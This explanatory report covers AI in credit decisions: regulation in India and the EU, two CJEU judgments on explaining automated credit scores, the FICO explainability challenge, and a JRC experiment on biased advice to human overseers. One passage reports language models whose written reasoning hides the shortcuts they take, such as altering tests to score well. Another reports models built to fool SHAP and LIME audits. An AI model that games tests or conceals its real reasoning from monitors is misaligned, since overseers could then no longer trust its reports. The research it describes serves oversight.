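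US regulators address model risk and advanced AI separately. Their revised model-risk guidance of April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI, according to Regulatory Council's *Bank AI Audits*. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, has since given its examiners a framework for advanced AI that covers credit decisions and includes risk tiers for agents. Because India covers both subjects in a single text, banks there do not have to work out which rules apply to a credit model with an agent attached, but for now the text contains less guidance on how to control the agent.

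### The securities and telecom regulators

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), which regulates the stock market, first addressed liability. Since February 2025, its regulations have made brokers, fund managers and other regulated firms solely responsible for the output of the AI tools they use, for investors' data and for compliance with the law, even when a vendor built the tool. Unlike the Reserve Bank's guidance, this rule is binding, but it doesn't specify how a firm should check a tool before relying on it. Investment advisers must also tell clients how extensively they use AI.

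SEBI proposed the missing procedures in June 2025. Firms would put senior managers with technical expertise in charge of AI models, test the models separately before launch, monitor them afterwards and keep enough documentation to explain and trace the results. Lighter rules would apply to uses that do not directly affect clients. The proposal resembles the Reserve Bank's draft, which makes compliance simpler for financial groups that own both a bank and a broker.

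The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India published draft guidelines on 30 October 2026. They are much less ambitious than its 2023 recommendation for an independent statutory authority covering AI in every sector, with legally binding obligations for high-risk uses that directly affect people. Telecom companies already make such decisions. Some use AI to label calls as suspected spam, and a shopkeeper whose number is mislabelled could lose customers without learning why they stopped answering.

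## Two European credit-score judgments on what an explanation must contain

When a company in the European Union uses software alone to refuse someone credit, it must give that person an explanation. The GDPR has required this since 2018 but does not specify how much the company must explain. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, answered much of that question in two judgments about credit scores.

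### The two GDPR provisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The CJEU treats the article as a ban, so a company can break it even if nobody objects. A company may still make such decisions if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In all three cases, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

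Article 15 of the GDPR lets people see the data an organisation holds about them. For automated decisions, Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences.

The GDPR guarantees this information only for decisions that Article 22 covers. A company that can point to a human decision-maker may therefore avoid both the ban and the duty to explain. Article 86 of the AI Act will close part of this gap, because it also covers decisions that people make with the help of a high-risk system.

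### SCHUFA: when a score is already a decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells lenders scores predicting whether a person will repay. It bases each score on how people with similar characteristics have behaved. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some entries she said were incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but said that the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint, and OQ then went to court.

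The German court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that it could, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Software alone produced the score, and the German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU reasoned that "decision" in Article 22 was broad enough to include calculating a probability.

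The judges also considered what would happen if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then have had no duty to explain the score, even though it could have done so. Any such duty would have fallen on the lender, which generally would not have had the information.

Under this reasoning, a scoring firm cannot avoid its duty to explain by pointing to a nominal human step. Suppose a bank has an employee sign every refusal. The firm still owes the applicant an explanation if the employee nearly always follows the score. If employees refuse 970 of every 1,000 applicants with low scores, the bank clearly draws strongly on the scores. If they read payslips and rent contracts and refuse only 600, the firm has a much better argument that the bank does not. The CJEU did not set a percentage.

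Applicants can't see these figures, since only the bank knows its override rate. The CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders use the scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Another scoring firm could claim that its clients decide more independently, and a court would need the clients' records to check.

The judgment less clearly covers a bank that built its own model. The CJEU was worried about a gap between two companies, whereas here one company has both the information and any duty to give it. The CJEU did not decide this point, but the same rule should apply, because an officer who approves whatever the bank's model recommends adds no more to the decision than one who approves whatever SCHUFA recommends.

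The judgment also put the legality of credit scoring in doubt, because an automated decision is illegal unless one of the exceptions applies. The German court looked for an exception in national law and found a provision on how companies may use scores, but it seriously doubted that this provision could authorise anyone to create them.

### Dun & Bradstreet: the procedure actually applied

The second case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet had found that CK could not afford it. When CK asked why, the firm replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this was not enough for CK to understand how the firm had arrived at the score. The firm provided nothing more, yet the City of Vienna, which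 had to enforce the ruling, decided that the firm had met its obligation. CK sued again, and the Vienna court referred the case to the CJEU.

There were signs that the explanation was also untrue. The information CK received showed very good credit standing, although the phone company had turned her down for poor credit standing.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU decided that a person can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to obtain the result. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easy to access, and must let the person understand which of their data the firm used. Because of the word "actually", if the Vienna court confirms that the phone company relied on a different result in CK's case, Dun & Bradstreet has to explain how it obtained that result.

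A company can't satisfy this test with a complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible. It also can't argue that its model is too complicated to explain, an excuse that India's national guidelines and the Korean AI Basic Act don't rule out.

The CJEU derived the test from the purpose of the right, which is to let people contest a decision. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had taken a quite different approach, proposing that CK receive the formula, the value the firm assigned to each of her characteristics, and a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule over twelve months. An auditor could use these to recalculate the score and check that the firm was telling the truth. Most customers could not, and an explanation they understand will usually be more useful to them, but they have to trust it unless a regulator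 or a court checks it.

The judges suggested that, for profiling like this, the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation, and a company can produce one even for a very complex model.

The suggestion lets the company choose which changes to mention. Suppose a customer would have been accepted with either 200 euros more income a month or an address two streets away. A company that mentions only the income has told the truth, but it has hidden the effect of the address, which a regulator would most want to know about. A court could prevent this by requiring the company to list every change that would have reversed the refusal by itself, at least among the data that counted most.

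### Two explanations of one refusal

Suppose a phone company refuses a customer automatically because of a score from a credit firm. The customer asks the firm why, and receives this reply:

> We assessed your creditworthiness using a recognised statistical method. The assessment took account of socio-demographic data and payment history, which we weighted equally. Your result did not meet our client's requirements. We cannot give further details because our method is a trade secret.

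This explanation would almost certainly fail. The customer learns two broad categories of data, but not which entries the firm used or whether they raised or lowered the score. The line about weighting resembles the one the Austrian court rejected. Attaching the formula would not help, because the customer still could not tell what had gone wrong.

The firm could have written this instead:

> On 3 March our software gave you 540 points out of 1,000. The phone company requires 600, so its system refused your application without anyone looking at it. We used your date of birth, your addresses and your record of paying bills. Everyone starts with 700 points. You lost 120 because our records show an electricity bill of 85 euros, unpaid since November, and another 40 because you moved twice in the past two years. Your date of birth made no difference. You would have had 660 points, enough for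 the contract, without the unpaid bill, but only 580 if the bill had remained and you had not moved. If you send us proof that you have paid the bill or that it is not yours, we will recalculate your score. You can also ask the phone company to have an employee review your application.

This version would plausibly pass because it identifies the data, describes how the firm used them, and shows what would have changed the result. Most importantly, the customer knows which bill to look for. A demanding judge might still ask why moving house should count against a customer.

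The explanation must also be true, which the firm can prove only with its records from 3 March. If the firm doesn't know the phone company's limit, it can say how many points the bill took off the score but not whether the bill caused the refusal. Firms that sell scores to hundreds of lenders may often not know the lenders' limits, but the lenders could solve this by telling customers the limits themselves.

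An Indian borrower has a weaker claim. The older Indian rules let the shopkeeper ask for the main reasons and see the credit file, but they give no right to learn how much the false entry raised the estimated risk or to have a person reconsider the application.

### Trade secrets go to a regulator or a court

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a trade secret excused it from telling CK anything more. Austrian law supported this argument, as it generally ruled out access that would compromise a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not permit such a rule, because the interests must be weighed in each case.

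A company that wants to withhold trade secrets or other people's data must now show them to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the company must disclose to the applicant. The GDPR's preamble adds that the outcome should not be a refusal to provide any information at all. In the example above, the credit firm might give the authority its whole points table. The authority could decide that the customer needs to know about the two deductions but not the other entries, and could also check the firm's letter against the table.

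Scoring firms have a reason to keep the table secret, since a competitor that collected a few hundred detailed letters could reconstruct much of it. They also worry that applicants will learn to manipulate their scores. This is a serious concern for a fraud model but much less so for a credit model, because an applicant who raises their score by paying bills on time is doing what the lender wants.

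A similar procedure in Telangana would have made someone weigh the software company's rights over Samagra Vedika's code against the interests of the families who had lost their rations.

The main weakness is delay. CK won in the Austrian court in October 2019, but the CJEU answered more than five years later, and the case then had to go back to Vienna. Few people would fight that long over a 10-euro phone contract. The judgment will help customers more if firms write better explanations before anybody sues, and firms are more likely to do so if regulators fine those that don't.

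### Fines, and a proposal to change Article 22

Regulators have begun to impose such fines. In September 2025, Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined a financial company 492,000 euros. The company had automatically refused credit cards to customers with good credit records and had not given them adequate reasons when they asked.

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority imposed a far larger fine, 825 million euros, on Uber over the way it deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that Uber's systems could flag and suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and that persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. The investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers. According to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Dutch DPA fines Uber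 EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the fine also covered Uber's failure to tell drivers enough about the profiling.

*Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Uber has appealed and that no human reviewed the deactivations. The lack of review makes this an easier case than SCHUFA. A platform that paid someone to click "confirm" on each deactivation would be a better test of Article 22. It would have both rated the drivers and removed them, so a court would have to settle the question that the SCHUFA judgment left open for banks with their own models.

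In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR that could change Article 22. They are separate from the AI Act changes that the EU has since adopted. One amendment would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. There is a reasonable case for this. A bank could nearly always hire more loan officers, so on a strict reading automated lending would hardly ever be necessary. But companies would also have less reason to involve a person before refusing someone. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the amendment would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards.

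The member states' governments appear to have dropped the change from an early compromise draft, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). They agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* describes that position's provisions on personal data, AI training and cookies, and mentions no change to Article 22. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the European Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027, and that its talks with the governments can begin only then. Until they agree on a text, the CJEU's interpretation of Article 22 stands.

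## The FICO credit challenge: does accuracy require a complex model?

A scoring firm whose model is a short points table can easily meet the CJEU's standard, because it can tell customers exactly which entries lost them points. Meeting it is much harder for a firm whose model combines hundreds of inputs in ways nobody can follow. Much better predictions of who will repay might justify accepting that difficulty, but a 2018 competition produced some of the best-known evidence that complex models may not provide them for credit data.

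### The competition and its data

The Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), which produces the leading consumer credit score in the United States, organised the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge with Google and academics from five universities. FICO released about 10,000 anonymised applications for home equity lines of credit, which let homeowners borrow against the value of their house. Each application had 23 features from credit bureau records, such as the average age of the applicant's accounts. Entrants had to predict whether the applicant would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years, and to explain both their model as a whole and its individual predictions.

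About half of the applicants fell behind on their payments, so tossing a coin would give 50 per cent accuracy. Ordinary borrowers default much less often, so a model that does well on this group will not necessarily do well on them.

A team that included Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, entered the challenge. In a 2019 article whose abstract appears in We Count's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI*, Rudin and the historian Joanna Radin say that the goal was to build a complicated black box, a model whose workings people cannot follow, and then explain it. They say one team broke the rules by submitting a fully interpretable model. But the challenge's description, preserved in OpenML's *FICO-HELOC-cleaned* (2023), asked only for models with "both high accuracy and explainability", so an interpretable model arguably qualified.

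### A model made of points tables

Banks have long used scorecards, which add up points for each fact about an applicant. The points usually represent odds rather than percentages. Suppose an applicant with a good income and no missed payments has a 10 per cent risk of default, which is odds of 1 to 9. With a low income alone, the risk is 20 per cent, so the low income multiplies the odds by 2.25. With a missed payment alone, it is 30 per cent, so the missed payment multiplies them by 3.86. If every 20 points double the odds, a low income adds 23 points and a missed payment adds 39. For an applicant with both, the scorecard gives:

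1/9 × 2.25 × 3.86 = 0.96, or a risk of 49 per cent

If half of the applicants with both problems default, the scorecard is almost exactly right, even though the two problems together raise the risk by more percentage points than the sum of their separate effects. A simple model can therefore capture some patterns that seem to need a complex one.

An additive model extends the scorecard by giving each feature its own curve, so that a first missed payment can matter much more than a fifth. It adds up the values of the curves and converts the total into a probability. Some additive models also include terms for pairs of features, so that a low income can matter more for someone with large debts.

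*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes the Duke team's two-layer model. The team sorted the 23 features into ten groups, such as late payments and length of credit history. Each group has a small scorecard that produces a probability of default, and a final scorecard weights and combines the ten probabilities.

The team divided the features into bands. For example, on a summary risk score where a higher number means a safer borrower, an applicant who scores below 64 gets 1.80 risk points, one who scores from 64 to 70 gets 1.02, and the points keep falling to −1.09 at 81 and above. The team set constraints so that a better score could never raise the estimated risk. Without them, a model may treat a longer credit history as a sign of risk because of a chance pattern in the data, and the lender would then have to give a baffling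 reason for a refusal.

The team's website showed how the model assessed an example applicant with a 95.2 per cent risk of default. Late payments contributed most to the result (1.97 points), followed by length of credit history (1.95). Within those groups, the website listed facts that an applicant could check against their credit file, such as an average account age of 48 months or less. These reasons come directly from the model's calculation, so no second method is needed to estimate them. The website could also display similar past applicants, but a real lender could offer this feature only if it did not reveal who they were.

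### Accuracy and prizes

Chen and colleagues compared their model with several alternatives. XGBoost builds many decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones, while a random forest averages the results of many separate trees. Logistic regression is the standard method behind scorecards. The table gives each model's accuracy and its AUC, which is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The team tried two versions of each neural network, and the table shows the one that did better with the bands.

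| Model | Accuracy with bands | AUC with bands | AUC with original features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 0.806 | |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 | 0.771 |
| XGBoost | 73.2% | 0.800 | 0.782 |
| Neural network, two layers | 73.1% | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| Neural network, eight layers | 72.2% | 0.792 | 0.750 |
| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 | 0.744 |

The leading models are so close in performance that their order means little. The bands made a bigger difference than the choice of model, adding 0.030 to the AUC of logistic regression and 0.018 to that of XGBoost. A single large points table was 73.6 per cent accurate, nearly as good as the two-layer model, so the second layer mainly makes the model easier to read.

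The team that designed the additive model also ran the comparison, which is a weakness in these results. Specialists in XGBoost or neural networks might have got better results from those models. But the team also gave the rival models the same bands and still found that added complexity gave no advantage.

IBM won the competition with an even simpler model. According to *AI Explainability 360* (2021), it consisted of two rules with three conditions each and was 72 per cent accurate, compared with about 74 per cent for the best model of any kind. However, it sorts applicants into only two groups, so a bank that wanted to lend only to people with a risk below 15 per cent could not use it to identify them. The Duke team received a separate recognition award. New York University's entry, also among the winners, came from undergraduates on a summer research programme (NYU Tandon's *Summer Undergraduate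 Research Students Score Big in the FICO Challenge*).

To judge the entries, FICO showed data scientists the explanations without the model's predictions, asked them to work out what the model had predicted, and timed them. This test favours short explanations, and it measures whether experts understand a model, not whether loan officers notice when it is wrong. FICO announced that the winners had demonstrated that "complex machine learning algorithms can also be explainable", but a winning model with six conditions seems an odd basis for a conclusion about complex algorithms.

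### Shapley values and counterfactual explanations

A lender that prefers a complex model can use post-hoc methods to explain it. One of the most popular, SHAP, is based on Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from teamwork among team members.

Suppose a complex model estimates a 50 per cent risk for the applicant with a low income and a missed payment, against a baseline of 10 per cent. Shapley values split this 40-point increase between the low income and the missed payment. If the low income is added first, it raises the risk from 10 to 20 per cent, contributing 10 points. If it is added second, after the missed payment has raised the risk to 30 per cent, it contributes 20. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 15 points. The missed payment contributes 20 points if added first and 30 if added second, so its Shapley value is 25.

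With more features, the method averages over every possible order. The value of feature *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

Here *n* is the number of features, *S* is any set of features that does not include *i*, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the model's estimate given only those features. The first part of the formula is the share of all possible feature orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*, which is always one half when there are two features. The second part is how much adding *i* to *S* changes the estimate.

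With FICO's 23 features, there are more than four million sets of other features to consider for each feature, so the software usually takes a sample or uses a shortcut that works for a particular type of model. It also needs a way to get predictions from only some of the features, because most models cannot run with missing values. SHAP fills the gaps with values from other applicants, so the result depends on which applicants the lender chooses.

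Applicants can easily misread Shapley values. Suppose the lender's limit is 22 per cent. An applicant might subtract the missed payment's 25 points from 50, get 25 per cent, which is still above the limit, and conclude that the missed payment made no difference to the refusal. Without the missed payment, though, the model would have estimated 20 per cent and the lender would have accepted the application.

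The applicant would have learned this directly from a counterfactual explanation. To produce one, the lender searches for the smallest change to the application that would reverse the decision, then runs the changed application through the model to confirm the result. Defining "smallest" is hard because someone has to decide whether 200 euros more income is a bigger change than six more months of credit history, and that choice can change the explanation. The search must also exclude changes that nobody can make, such as becoming younger.

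### Explanations that disagree or mislead

Two sound methods can give the same applicant different reasons. If the lender's limit were 35 per cent, fixing either the low income or the missed payment would be enough. A counterfactual explanation might mention only the low income, while the Shapley values would rank the missed payment first. In 2022 Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six post-hoc methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* and found that they often ranked different features as most important. Data scientists tended to use rules of thumb to choose between them.

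Chen and colleagues give an example from consumer credit scores. A customer may get praise for using little of their available credit, along with a warning that having fewer than five accounts makes them look risky. Both statements may describe the model accurately, but the customer cannot tell from them whether to open another account.

A dishonest firm can also manipulate explanations. SHAP and a similar method, LIME, feed a model altered versions of real applications, many of which don't resemble any real person's. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues built a model that could recognise these artificial cases. The model used race to decide real cases and a harmless rule to decide artificial ones, and the explanations often pointed to the harmless rule.

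In 2021, Slack and colleagues showed that a firm could also train a model to produce misleading counterfactual explanations. In 2023, Gabriel Laberge and colleagues hid a model's reliance on a sensitive characteristic by choosing which people SHAP compared each applicant with. The same year, Zachariah Carmichael and Walter Scheirer published a method for detecting the kind of attack that Slack had first demonstrated.

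An auditor who gets only the firm's explanations is therefore much easier to fool than one who can test the working model with real applications.

Rudin's more basic objection applies to honest firms too. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be a copy of the model, and nobody would need the black box. Any simpler account must be wrong about some cases. This is a strong argument against methods that replace the model with a simpler imitation. It is weaker against counterfactuals, which are true statements about what the real model does but leave most of it undescribed.

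### Is there a tradeoff?

Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The claim mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of borrowers with columns for income and missed payments. Rudin argues that simple models often do about as well as complex ones on such data, after some preparation of the data. The FICO data suited this argument unusually well because each of the 23 features already meant something to a person, as the team acknowledged in its original entry, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018).

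Images and text are different from credit data. One dark pixel in an X-ray means nothing without its neighbours, so a points table for pixels would be useless. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that deep neural networks generally perform best where data is plentiful, and that additive models lose accuracy when outcomes depend on combinations of many features. In slides published by the Philadelphia Fed, Rudin says that interpretable models can match black boxes even at recognising images. That may be true of some image tasks, but no interpretable model can read contracts or write software as well as a large language model.

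Credit data was supposed to be a strong case for Rudin's argument, but recent results are less favourable to it. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 methods on 14 sets of loan data. The best was TabPFN-3, a foundation model for tables, with an average AUC of 0.764. CatBoost, which builds trees much like XGBoost, scored 0.750, and logistic regression scored 0.715. This means that out of 1,000 random pairs of a defaulter and a non-defaulter, TabPFN-3 would on average rate the defaulter as riskier in 764, and logistic regression in 715. TabPFN-3 beat logistic regression on all 14 datasets.

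Developers train a foundation model of this kind in advance on huge numbers of artificial tables. The bank then gives it a table of past borrowers and their outcomes, along with the new applicants, and it predicts the new outcomes in one step. This helps most when data is scarce. With only 750 borrowers, TabPFN-3 scored 0.700, CatBoost 0.677 and logistic regression 0.673. Small lenders may therefore gain the most from these models, though they have the fewest staff able to check them.

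The result does not settle the dispute, because Baesens and colleagues did not test modern additive models, and their logistic regression did not use bands like the Duke team's. On the FICO data, those bands raised the AUC of logistic regression by 0.030. The gap between logistic regression and TabPFN-3 is 0.049, so bands would close more than half of it if they helped as much on the other datasets. TabPFN-3 also underestimated the average default rate on all 14 datasets, by 1.4 percentage points on average, whereas logistic regression was almost exactly right. A bank with 10,000 loans would have about 140 more defaults than it expected. The bank could correct this with a separate adjustment if it knew about the problem.

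*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) supplies part of the missing comparison. Its additive model ranked in the top third on a large collection of datasets, against 29 other methods for predicting quantities and 32 for predicting categories. The paper also reports that the additive structure had benefits when the new data differed from the training data, as it would for a bank that trained its model in good years and then faced a recession. However, the model includes interactions between features, and 23 features form 253 pairs. If an additive model used most of those pairs, it would still be transparent in principle, but reading it would be exhausting.

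Other researchers are trying to make neural networks interpretable. *XNNTab* (2025) describes one such network, which matched every black-box model in its main comparison on two datasets but performed slightly worse than XGBoost and random forest on another. Recent studies typically find small losses like this, and whether they matter depends on the decision. A large lender might earn millions from an extra 0.01 of AUC, while a welfare office might care more about being able to correct its mistakes.

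Foundation models are still improving in performance. In the developers' own ranking, reported in *TabPFN-3* (2026), an enhanced version of the model beat even a system that takes four hours to combine many models. Research into how these models work is at a much earlier stage. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) may be the first analysis of a TabPFN model's internal workings, and it finds recognisable structure. This is encouraging for researchers, but a bank cannot yet use it to explain why it refused someone a loan.

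These models also make the other requirements harder to meet. A bank can keep using a points table after it deletes the records it used to set the points, but TabPFN-3 needs past borrowers' data whenever it makes a prediction. An applicant's score can therefore change because the bank added or removed other people's records. To reproduce a disputed score a year later, the bank would have to keep the exact borrower records the model used for the original prediction, which conflicts with data minimisation.

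Rudin has proposed a rule, quoted in IAPA's *Stop Gambling with Black Box and Explainable Models on High-Stakes Decisions*, that a black box should be used for a high-stakes decision only if no interpretable model is equally accurate. Read literally, the rule might now permit TabPFN-3 for most lending, since TabPFN-3 will often be slightly more accurate than an interpretable model. A more useful rule would require the lender to build a good interpretable model as well, report the difference in accuracy, and justify choosing the black box. The Reserve Bank of India comes close to this in its draft, where it asks for extra controls on models that a bank cannot fully explain, but it does not ask the bank to try a simpler model first.

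### Language models that write out their reasoning

Many large language models write out their reasoning in plain words before they answer, but this does not necessarily solve the problem. Nothing in the way they produce text guarantees that the written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually led to the answer. If a bank asked one to assess the shopkeeper's application, it could get a fluent paragraph about irregular income and a missed repayment that did not reflect how the model reached its answer.

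Researchers test a model's written reasoning by changing something that affects its answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions, but their reasoning gave other grounds for the choice. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, mentioned the hints it used only about a quarter of the time. Models have improved greatly since then, but Anthropic still treats written reasoning cautiously when it investigates why a model misbehaved.

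Training can make the problem worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut means getting a high score without doing the task properly, for example by altering a test instead of fixing the program. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end. These figures come from Google's full safety report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

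Words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26 per cent. If that means 1,260 shortcuts for every 1,000 at the start, the number of unmentioned ones rose from 112 to about 459. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought that the model was behaving better. Google found that mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the change. The run with the penalty was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

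Anthropic made a mistake similar to Google's. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the company exposed about 8 per cent of the reasoning texts to the training reward for one of its models, Claude Mythos. The same error affected two other models and went unnoticed for a long time.

A bank that penalised a model for giving unacceptable reasons could cause the same problem. Suppose the model's reasoning sometimes mentioned the applicant's neighbourhood, and the bank trained the model until the references disappeared. The neighbourhood might still influence the decisions, but the reasoning would no longer show it. It would be better for the bank to remove the neighbourhood from the application and test whether the decisions change.

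The same kind of test can check whether the reasons are complete. The bank could run 1,000 applications twice, changing only the applicant's name the second time. Language models often give different answers to identical questions, so the bank should also run the unchanged applications twice for comparison. If 20 decisions change between identical runs and 80 change with the names, the names probably account for about 60 of the changes. If the reasoning never mentions a name despite this effect, the bank should not send it to customers as an explanation.

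A safer design would use the language model only to read the shopkeeper's bank statements and fill in monthly income, existing debts and missed repayments. A points table would then calculate the risk. The model might still misread a statement, but an officer could check each figure against the document, and the shopkeeper could see how many points they had lost for the missed repayment.

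## An experiment on whether human overseers correct a biased system

A loan officer who can check each figure against a bank statement has a good chance of catching a model's mistake, but many overseers see only a few facts about a stranger and a recommendation. The law still expects them to notice if the recommendation is discriminatory. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, tested whether professionals in that position correct a biased system. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) concluded that they do not, and that overseers can add biases of their own.

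### How the experiment worked

In February 2023 the team recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to serve as applicants whose performance it could measure. The first task imitated a job, and participants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. The second imitated a loan. Participants received 100 units of experimental money, worth 4.30 euros, which grew to 300 units, and they chose how much to pay back. On average they returned 108 units.

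The team then trained two kinds of AI model to predict who would do well. The "generic" AI used each applicant's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" AI left out gender and nationality. The team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that this reduced accuracy from about 91 to 84.5 per cent. The team had no separate test data, so both figures may be too high.

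That summer, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking chose between the applicants. One group worked alone, one had the fair AI and one had the generic AI. Each person first stated which characteristics they cared about and which type of applicant they preferred, then picked one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Recruiters earned money for every sum their chosen applicant had solved correctly, and lenders kept what their chosen borrower had repaid.

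Recruiters saw the AI's overall grade for each applicant, explained by pluses or minuses for each characteristic. A recruiter using the generic AI might see two pluses beside "male" and two minuses beside "female". The team also warned this group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate. But most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either AI than by using their own judgement, so those with the generic AI had a financial reason to accept its bias, and an employer's targets can create the same pressure.

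### What the overseers did

The professionals mostly ignored the advice. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, and neither group earned more than the people who worked alone.

The advice still changed whom they chose.

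| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 460 | 474 | 477 |
| Gender | Favoured women | Bias disappeared | Favoured men |
| Nationality | Favoured Germans | Bias not reduced | Favoured Germans |

People can largely ignore an AI and still pick up its bias. Suppose they choose between a man and a woman 1,000 times, and the AI recommends the man in 800 of those pairs. If they follow the AI 55 per cent of the time, whichever sex it recommends, they choose 530 men (440 on the AI's advice and 90 against it) and 470 women. A gap of 60 remains because they reject recommendations of men and women at the same rate. To remove the bias, they would have to reject recommendations of men at a higher rate than recommendations of women.

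Germans tended to prefer German applicants and Italians preferred Italians, and the professionals who stated a preference acted on it. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair AI to suit their preferences and followed the generic AI more often when it agreed with them. But their measurements support a simpler explanation. Preferences had about the same influence on choices in all three groups, so the AI's bias and the person's bias seem to have added together.

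There is much less evidence on employers' norms. It comes from interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers from the experiment, who saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They put the company's interests above their own idea of fairness. The experiment did not vary what the employer wanted, so it cannot show how much such loyalty changes decisions.

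The setting was also artificial. The professionals decided about strangers for a few euros, could not ask for another document, and would never meet the people they turned down. Recruiters making real hires might take more care, but they would also face pressure from managers and deadlines.

### Experiments in which people followed the AI

The JRC team found algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Other experiments have found the opposite. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), more than 500 people screened CVs for 16 occupations with simulated AI that preferred candidates of particular races. According to the University of Washington, their choices showed little bias without the AI's suggestions but mirrored its bias with them. HR Dive, a trade publication, reports that people followed even severely biased AI about 90 per cent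 of the time.

The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell what caused the gap between 90 and 55 per cent. The JRC's warning about discrimination, or writing down their own preferences first, may have made people more sceptical. Still, biased advice made people's choices more biased in both experiments.

Expertise offers some protection against bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share they rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the last 40 mammograms. A hospital would be unlikely to keep a tool with that error rate,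 but the first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it.

Language models can mislead doctors in the same way. *When AI steers clinicians wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, summarises a trial in which 44 physicians worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The researchers put serious errors into the suggestions one group received, and that group reasoned significantly worse. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI. This was clearly not enough, though the trial can't show whether it helped because there was no untrained group. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires much less, only that overseers can remain aware of automation bias.

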